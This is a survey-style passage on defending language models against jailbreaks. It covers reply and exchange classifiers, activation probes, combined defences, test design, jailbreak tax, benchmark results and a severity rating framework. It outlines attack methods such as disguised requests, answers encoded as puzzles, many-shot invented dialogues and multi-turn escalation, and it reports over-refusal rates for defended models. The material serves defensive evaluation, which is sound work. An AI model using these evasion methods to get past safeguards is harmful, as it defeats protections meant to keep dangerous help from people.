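A filter on replies can catch attacks that a filter on requests misses, because an attacker can disguise the request but usually needs a readable answer. For example, if an office assistant model must not reveal where the biscuits are, a user may get past the request filter by asking for a story about a hungry clerk. If the story names the right cupboard, the reply filter can catch it without detecting the disguise in the request.

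The attacker can respond by disguising the answer too. If the puzzle renames the cupboards after planets, the reply "Saturn" gives away the secret but looks innocent on its own. A filter can detect this only if it processes the puzzle along with the reply.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found two weaknesses in Anthropic's older system. Some attackers hid a request from the input classifier by scattering pieces of it through harmless text. Others got the model to answer in a form that made little sense without the prompt.

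Such disguises also make the model less capable. The team tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model's score fell from 74% without a disguise to 49% with one attack and 32% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get a worse answer, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that other attacks might reduce the model's capability less.

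The team responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the input while the model is still writing. It used about 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model now read the output. The team then reduced the computation with two-stage screening. A small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one, which decides what to block. The small classifier can tolerate many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check.

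Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tested all three arrangements. The next table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The last column shows compute use relative to the exchange classifier.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries sent | Per million queries | Relative cost |
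|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output pair | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.67 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage screening | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.19 |

Testers found vulnerabilities at a lower rate in the newer systems, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have revealed about four vulnerabilities, so finding two is weak evidence of an improvement. The older system also guarded a different Claude model, and the team changed the test questions and the payments before testing the two-stage system. The time needed to find an attack is some further evidence of improvement. Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier achieved this, and it took 100 hours.

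### Reading the model's own calculations

The latest version saves more computing by using numbers that the main model has already produced. As a language model processes a token, it computes a long list of internal values called activations. A linear probe turns these into a probability of harm:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top a_t + b)$$

Here $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training the probe, and $\sigma$ converts the weighted sum of the activations plus $b$ into a number between 0 and 1. This takes very little computing. During training, the team averages the sum over several consecutive tokens so that a whole conversation isn't flagged because of one misleading token.

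Another reason probes may help with disguises is that they use the main model's own processing of the text. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt warned that a filter less capable than the main model can miss codes that the main model understands, and a probe should narrow that gap. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers pick up partly different signs of harm and work better together than either does alone.

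In the final system, a probe screens everything, and a probe and a separate classifier together make the second check. It used one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier and about 1/27 of that of the older pair. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and no attack got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an undefended model would.

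This is the strongest published evidence for any defence in this section, but Anthropic tested its own product, and bounty programmes can miss jailbreaks. Participants in the programme had also failed to find a fully detailed universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without probes, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Combined defences

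An operator without Anthropic's resources can combine published defences. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 15 of them and many combinations. They chose five representative attacks from a set of 19 and tested each defence against them on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They measured answer quality on three other models by having a judge compare answers to ordinary questions.

Both columns in the next table show relative changes in percent, so a 50% reduction in attack success could mean a fall from 80% to 40%.

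| Defence | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ten safe examples | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| Warning | 18.1 | −6.7 |
| Safe examples, then a warning | 30.5 | −13.9 |
| Prompt Guard 2, a small input classifier | 54.0 | −0.8 |
| WildGuard, a larger input classifier | 79.9 | −9.6 |
| Both input classifiers | 86.7 | −9.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 on the output | 67.0 | −4.1 |

Text added to the prompt was much less effective than the better classifiers. The 12.1% for safe examples is also far below what Wei and colleagues found against transferred suffixes, probably in part because Luo and Han let attackers try repeatedly and counted an attack as successful if any attempt worked. A defence that only makes each attempt less likely to work is much less useful when attackers can keep trying.

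Combining Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard helped, cutting attack success by 87%. If the two classifiers missed attacks independently, the cut would have been roughly 91%, so they evidently miss some of the same attacks.

Luo and Han recommend three combinations for different needs. The table shows each combination's effects, the size of the added models in billions of parameters, and the added delay in seconds.

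| Priority | Defences | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added size | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two input classifiers, a warning, three output classifiers | 97.4 | −9.2 | 43.1 | 2.16 |
| Answer quality | Two input classifiers, two output classifiers | 94.6 | −7.8 | 35.1 | 0.48 |
| Low memory use | Two input classifiers | 86.7 | −9.6 | 7.1 | none |

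For most operators, the second combination seems a better trade-off than the first. Leaving out the warning and one output classifier lowers protection by less than three points and cuts the delay by more than three-quarters.

The combinations also worked on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where they reduced attack success by 85% to 100%. Luo and Han also gave these models 250 harmless requests that look harmful. Neither model rejected any without defences, but they rejected three with the smallest combination and 18 to 20 with the two larger ones. Luo and Han attribute many of these rejections to extreme borderline cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card. A service for novelists or security trainers might receive such questions every day.

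None of the five representative attacks was a few-shot or many-shot jailbreak. One of the original 19 had a variant that included a few worked examples, and the study left out attacks that exploit conversation history. The results are a good reason to use more than one kind of defence, but they don't show which combination best resists a prompt containing 200 invented exchanges.

### Limits on access and length

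A provider can also reject assistant messages that its model did not write. ChatGPT and Claude.ai already work this way. To do the same in an API, the provider would have to store each conversation itself or check every submitted assistant message against a record.

Developers could no longer edit a saved conversation, continue one that began with another company's model, or show the model a task through sample replies in the assistant's role. They also couldn't use In-Context Defense in its usual form, because its example refusals are invented assistant messages.

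The rule would not stop an attacker from pasting a transcript into a single user message, so it works best with input sanitisation. The attacker can still invent other labels for the speakers. In Anil and colleagues' tests with insults, unusual labels seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had not covered them.

A simpler defence is to limit the length of a prompt. At about 270 tokens per exchange, a limit of 16,000 tokens leaves room for 59 examples and a limit of 4,000 for about 14. The 16,000-token limit would not have protected Claude 2.0, which answered between 14% and 37% of harmful requests after 64 examples, depending on the category. The 4,000-token limit would have protected Claude 2.0 fairly well, but not the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was already answering many requests after ten examples.

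A looser limit on prompt length might still prevent the sudden failures that Kim and colleagues saw in two models when prompts filled the context window. Halving the permitted length would have avoided them.

How much a limit on prompt length harms users depends on the product. A shop's help desk can limit customers to a page of text with little harm, since few of them need more. The same limit would defeat the purpose of a service that reviews contracts or software, because people use it for long documents.

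Luo and Han note that a provider may also apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break its rules. This makes it harder to search for a new jailbreak, since the search may take thousands of attempts that the provider can notice. It is less effective against someone who already has a working attack built from examples, which may need only one prompt.

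## How defenders test against example attacks

A useful test has to measure how often a model gives harmful help as the number of examples grows, and show whether the examples are the cause. The second part is harder because, as Kim and colleagues found, harmless or meaningless text can sometimes weaken refusals too.

### Setting up the test

The tester first decides which abilities to give the attacker, such as pasting a transcript into one message, forging assistant messages through an API, or controlling the whole prompt of a downloaded model. The tester also decides whether to attack the model alone or the whole service, including its filters. A buyer can learn little from a test of the service about another product that runs the same model without those filters.

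Both the examples and the final requests should be new to the model and to the designers of the defence. Safety training may have covered public collections such as AdvBench, and testing on the same material would make the model look safer than it is. The final requests must also differ from those in the examples, or the model could answer them by copying from the prompt.

The number of examples should double at each step, from 1 to 2 to 4 and so on up to 256, and then continue to the limit of the context window. Doubling spaces the points evenly on a logarithmic chart, which helps in fitting the slope. A run with no examples shows how many requests the model answers without them. The longest prompts are worth the extra computation because some of the models in Kim's study failed suddenly at those lengths after resisting all the shorter prompts.

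At each length, the tester should draw several sets of examples and try each set in several orders. Changing only the order, as Kim's team did, makes the results look more certain than they are.

Each attack prompt needs two controls with the same instructions and final request. One control replaces the harmful exchanges with harmless questions and answers, and the other replaces them with ordinary prose. All three prompts should have the same number of tokens. Matching the number of examples isn't enough, because harmless answers may be shorter than harmful ones. Comparing the three success rates shows how much of the effect comes from the harmful content, the question-and-answer format and the length.

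A company can afford such a test, but it is a large expense for a student. With 100 requests, nine lengths from 1 to 256 examples, three kinds of text and five sets of examples, the tester collects 13,500 replies. At 270 tokens per exchange, the prompts total about 207 million tokens, half of them in the prompts with 256 examples. Using the same examples for many requests saves computing, because the software can store and reuse the model's processing of the shared opening, but it makes the replies less independent of one another.

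### Checking for side effects

A model that refuses everything passes a test that measures only resistance to attacks. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts, therefore pairs each prompt with a harmless counterpart. It reports separate scores for harmful content and over-refusal, so developers can see when improving the first worsens the second.

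Defenders should test harmless requests after the same long prompts they use for harmful ones. A defence may make the model refuse any request that follows the examples, and a test with short harmless questions would miss this. The test set should also include legitimate prompts that look like attacks, such as a moderator's labelled examples of abuse.

Defenders can also test whether the model still learns from examples in the prompt by giving it a task with an unstated rule, as Ackerman and Panickssery did. Accuracy should rise with the number of examples as quickly with the defence as without it. A benchmark with no examples in the prompt can't detect damage to this ability.

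### What counts as a success

Every way of scoring replies makes its own mistakes.

| Method | Likely false success | Likely missed success |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | A refusal in unlisted words, or a change of subject | A harmful answer that opens with an apology |
| Judge model | Harmful text repeated from the prompt, or a willing reply with nothing useful in it | An answer in a code or jargon the judge can't follow |
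| Human review | Confident instructions that only an expert would know are wrong | A useful detail that only an expert would notice |
| Likelihood of a set answer | A rise caused by the longer prompt while the model still refuses | A harmful answer in different words |

A judge model should normally see only the final request and the reply. If it also reads 256 harmful exchanges, it may flag a harmless reply because of the text around it, and the examples might change the judge's behaviour as they change the target's. A reply that makes no sense without the full prompt needs a separate check by someone who has read both.

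Small errors by the judge matter a great deal when successes are rare. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $s$ the share of real successes that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then

$$r = ps + (1-p)f \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

If the judge catches 90% of successful attacks ($s = 0.90$) and wrongly flags 4% of failed ones ($f = 0.04$), a measured success rate of 10% means a true rate of about 7%. A model that never complied would still have a measured rate of 4%. To estimate $s$ and $f$, people should review every reply the judge flags and a random sample of the rest. A random sample of 100 replies from the whole set might contain only one or two successes, too few to show how often the judge misses them.

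### Compliant answers can be poor answers

Even a perfect record of when a model complied doesn't show whether the attacker got anything useful. Judging that directly requires an expert and a version of the model without refusals for comparison. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

One team of researchers tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, 1,000 school mathematics problems, and harder competition problems. The team made some models refuse these subjects through the system message and others through fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team reworded mathematics problems with alarming vocabulary to trigger the model's existing refusals. A parallel version about mythical creatures and potions served as the baseline, so that the effect of strange subject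 matter alone would not be counted as damage.

The team then tried eight kinds of jailbreak and checked whether the answers were correct. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that an attack destroys:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy of jailbroken answers}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The second accuracy covers only the questions the model answered, which keeps the quality of the answers separate from the attack's success rate.

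Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of the school problems before the attack. Under the rewriting attack PAIR, the tax (the share of the original accuracy lost) reached 91% according to the results section, or 92% according to the abstract. A 91% tax would leave about 8% of the answers correct. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered over 99% of the alarming problems under PAIR and a related attack called TAP, but its accuracy dropped by up to 26%. Attacks with similar success rates could have very different taxes, and the tax did not consistently rise or fall with harder problems or larger models.

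Many-shot attacks with 50, 100 and 200 examples reduced accuracy little or not at all in most of these tests, as one would expect of attacks that leave the final request in plain words. But they were also among the weaker attacks. When a system message told Llama 3.1 70B to refuse biosecurity questions, they got answers to fewer than 20% of them. The accuracy figure therefore covers a minority of questions, perhaps the easier ones, and examples on the forbidden subject may have helped the model answer. An attack with examples can also make an answer worse. Nikolić and colleagues describe a model that, when attacked with 100 examples, explained its arithmetic in detail and arrived at 7 instead of 20.

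By the same formula, the two disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Opus 4 had taxes of 34% and 57%. A defender who counts every compliant reply as equally harmful will overrate such attacks compared with plain many-shot prompts.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester runs 100 independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives

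$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

A model that fails 3% of the time would show no failures in about one out of twenty tests of 100 trials each, so a tester who sees none can't rule out a failure rate of about 3% with 95% confidence. After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes around 3,000 such trials.

At a rate of 3%, 23 independent attempts give an attacker an even chance of at least one success.

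Trials that share a request or a set of examples also count for less than they seem to. Say the 100 trials consist of 20 requests, each tried in five orders. If the correlation between results for the same request is $\rho$, the trials carry roughly the information of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{100}{1 + (5-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$ that is 33, and the upper limit rises from 3% to about 9%. A hundred different requests would be a better use of the same computing.

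The limit applies only to attacks like those tested. If all 100 prompts contained 32 examples, the limit doesn't apply to prompts with 256.

### Adaptive tests

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. In an example attack, the attacker can change the format, content or length of the examples after seeing what the defence blocks. A fixed list of attacks doesn't change in response to the defence, and once the list is public, a developer can train against it.

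FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran one of the larger tests with a fixed list in July 2026. It collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each of four models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the search found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, at about $58 for a working one, and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200 of spending.

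By the $3/n$ rule, no successes among 1,000 random attacks means that probably fewer than 0.3% of such random combinations would work on those two models. This estimate doesn't cover attacks that use a technique outside the list. On Grok, the random search found 63 universal jailbreaks and the experts' combinations found 385, so the choice of attacks matters even within the list. FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum that models should pass, which is the right use for it. Five days after the launch, its chief executive and a co-author published *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), which states that the safeguards of frontier models are not robust and that researchers consistently find ways around them.

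Xander Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, has had similar results when looking for new attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on work that included OpenAI's GPT-5, Davies reports that the team jailbroke every frontier model it examined, although doing so had become much harder. The team looks for methods that keep working throughout a harmful project requiring many exchanges with the model, a stricter standard than a single bad reply.

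An adaptive test should report how often the attackers succeeded, how many queries they sent, how long they worked, and what they knew. The final score should come from requests they didn't use while developing the attack. Otherwise an attack fitted to ten practice questions may look more general than it is.

Fixed lists of attacks still have one clear use, which is to identify defences that fail against attacks already in circulation. Testers do not need to devise stronger attacks to show that those defences are weak.

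### An audit of input-side defences

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, relied on this reasoning in an August audit of six defences that act on a user's input. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including role-play, hypothetical scenarios and paraphrase, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, without adapting the attacks to the defences.

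Four of the models refused all 100 prompts even without a defence, so nearly all the successful attacks were on Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. The table gives attack success rates in percent for five of the defences.

| Defence | What it does | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24 | 56 | 13.3 |
| SmoothLLM | Swaps random characters in ten copies and takes a majority vote | 38 | 49 | 15.2 |
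| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and filters what remains | 20 | 43 | 13.2 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masks 30% of the words and has the model restore them | 36 | 28 | 10.7 |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites the prompt seven ways and takes a vote | 32 | 62.5 | 16.0 |
| Perplexity filter | Looks for improbable strings of text | 11 | 52 | 11.5 |

Most of these defences target attacks that add a machine-generated string of characters to a request. Swapping a few characters can break such a string, but it leaves the meaning of a role-play scenario intact. A faithful paraphrase of a prompt keeps any harmful request in it. The attacks in the audit were also fluent, and the perplexity measure flagged none of them.

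Pratap and colleagues stress that defences can make a model less safe, because attacks succeeded more often than on the undefended model in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence. The largest increase was Phi-4's, from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM, with a p-value of about 0.03. That is weak evidence, because the increase was picked out of 30 comparisons and the p-value wasn't corrected for their number. The defence can't have caused some of the other increases. Gemma 4's rate rose from 0% to 5% with a perplexity filter, which can block a prompt but can't alter a reply. Variation between runs or a fault in the test software must explain that increase, and may explain others of similar size. Granite's fall from 56% to 28% under Self-Denoised Smoothing is too large to explain this way, so that defence did help Granite.

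The sixth defence monitored conversations in which the attacker split a harmful aim across four turns. The attack succeeded in 42% of 6,000 conversations, and in 76% of those with DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-turn prompt. The monitor raised no alarm in 88% of the successful attacks and raised one in 15% of the unsuccessful ones. Its designers had not specified how to combine evidence across turns, so the auditors supplied their own rule, and a different rule might have done better.

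None of the six attack families was a few-shot or many-shot jailbreak. A prompt full of invented dialogues is also fluent text with harmful content spread throughout, so there is reason to expect these defences to do poorly against it, but this would need to be tested.

### Who did the refusing

In a defended system, the guard may block a prompt, or the model may decline a prompt that the guard let through. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted these refusals separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, an audit also from August. When a guard blocks a prompt, it sends a fixed message in place of an answer from the model, so the tester can count exact copies of that message as the guard's refusals and use a judge to find the model's own refusals among the remaining replies.

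The guard's share of the credit is then

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{guard blocks}}{\text{guard blocks} + \text{model refusals}}$$

Zhang and colleagues put WildGuard, a guard that reads only text, in front of two open models and tested 100 prompts in each condition. They measured the guard's share of all the prompts that either it or the model stopped. When the harmful request was in an image, the guard received only a harmless line of text and blocked nothing, so its share was 0%. When the request was encoded, the guard blocked 28 to 30 prompts and the models refused another 34 to 44, so its share was 41% to 45%. When the testers gave the guard the decoded request, it blocked 98 prompts and its share rose to 99%.

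The last condition can't occur in a real service, because the guard wouldn't receive a decoded copy of the attack. But the team found that released test software made this mistake easy, because it stored each prompt in one field without distinguishing what the attacker sent from the request recorded in the benchmark. Correcting the error for another defence, ECSO, shrank its largest apparent reduction in attack success from 63 points to 3.

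The same error could occur in a many-shot test. A tester might give a guard only the final request from the benchmark, although a deployed guard would receive that request after hundreds of invented exchanges, possibly cut off to fit its context window. The guard would then perform far better in the test than in use.

To judge how much harm a guard prevents, a tester needs to know how often the attack succeeds without it, as well as the share of requests refused with it. In one image test, a text guard and a guard that could also read images appeared almost equally safe, with 91 and 100 refusals out of 100, but the text guard had produced none of the 91. With Pixtral, a model that answered many such requests, the attack succeeded 60% of the time with no guard, about as often with either of two text guards, and 2% of the time with the guard that could read images.

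### Single-turn and multi-turn results

Most public benchmarks score one reply to one prompt. In *Proprietary Problems*, a May report for the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared results from single prompts with results from longer conversations. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models and ran a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could respond to refusals.

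The table shows attack success rates for some of the models, in percent.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |

On single-turn scores alone, Nova 2 Lite would rank the same as Grok with reasoning turned off, but it had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. For eight of the models, the single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 points.

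The two tests used different prompts, so the gap isn't purely the effect of extra turns. Conley and Chang chose many of the prompts for their difficulty, and they describe the rates as properties of their test set, not estimates of real-world risk. They also calculated their margins of error as if every multi-turn attack were independent, although the attacks came from only 1,456 conversations. These problems make small differences unreliable, but not the largest ones.

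Cisco's study did not test example attacks separately. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* lists the five main multi-turn strategies as role-play, ambiguous context, reframing after a refusal, splitting up information, and gradual escalation. The model writes its own replies in all five, unlike in a many-shot prompt, so neither column of the table predicts how a model would respond to a many-shot prompt.

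### What public tests report

The public programmes of 2026 mostly publish totals across many kinds of attack. The main measure in the jailbreak version of MLCommons's AILuminate is the "Resilience Gap", the drop in a model's safety score under attack. MLCommons reports that all 39 models tested did worse under attack than in ordinary use. In the February version, MLCommons (2026) invites researchers to add well-documented techniques to later releases, which is one way a standard many-shot test could be introduced.

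The security company Gray Swan opened a public tracker with 17 benchmarks on 1 December. Gray Swan (2026) notes that AI laboratories keep much of their own evaluation data private, and makes its own results free to examine and reuse. The prompt injection benchmark records whether an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Attackers succeeded least often against Gemini 4 Argon, at 2.3%. A success rate over a stated number of attempts is more useful to a defender than a rate for one attempt, and many-shot tests could report it too. The results also show that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

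None of these totals shows how the success rate changes with the number of examples. A developer's system card, the document that describes a new model's tests, has the same limitation if it gives one jailbreak rate for all techniques. A model with a low overall rate could resist disguised requests almost perfectly but become much more vulnerable as examples are added, or the reverse. To be useful for judging example attacks, a card would have to give the success rate at several numbers of examples, the longest prompt tested, the results for harmless text of equal length, and whether the provider's filters were on.

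It should also state the model's settings. Turning on reasoning cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn attack success rate by 45 percentage points. Help Net Security reports that the Cisco team found no such effect reported in any public benchmark or model card it reviewed.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

After a test finds a working attack, the developer has to decide how urgently to respond. In autumn 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3.

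| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing tools and models | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target only | Unrelated kinds of cyberattack, with no redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up and use it |

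The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating. A jailbreak that is easy to find and works on everything still counts for little if it gives the attacker nothing that other tools don't already offer. A score of 0 means that ordinary security practice should handle the flaw, not that the flaw is harmless.

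The framework is a draft. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum was taking comments until 21 December, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advised against relying on the system before then. The framework closely resembles a scheme Anthropic proposed in July, which SecurityBrief UK describes as running from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and using nearly the same four measures.

Many-shot jailbreaking would probably get a 3 for ease of discovery, since Anthropic published the method in 2024. Its ease of deployment depends on whether someone has already shared a suitable set of examples. Developers have to measure capability gain, which depends partly on the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken. An attack that leaves accuracy intact can bring the model close to its unguarded performance. The same prompt could get a 3 on a capable model that answers it fully and a 0 on a weak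 model that offers nothing new. A rating therefore applies only to an attack on a particular model. The same jailbreak also offers less of an advantage as public tools improve, so developers can't compare ratings from different years without scoring the older attack again.
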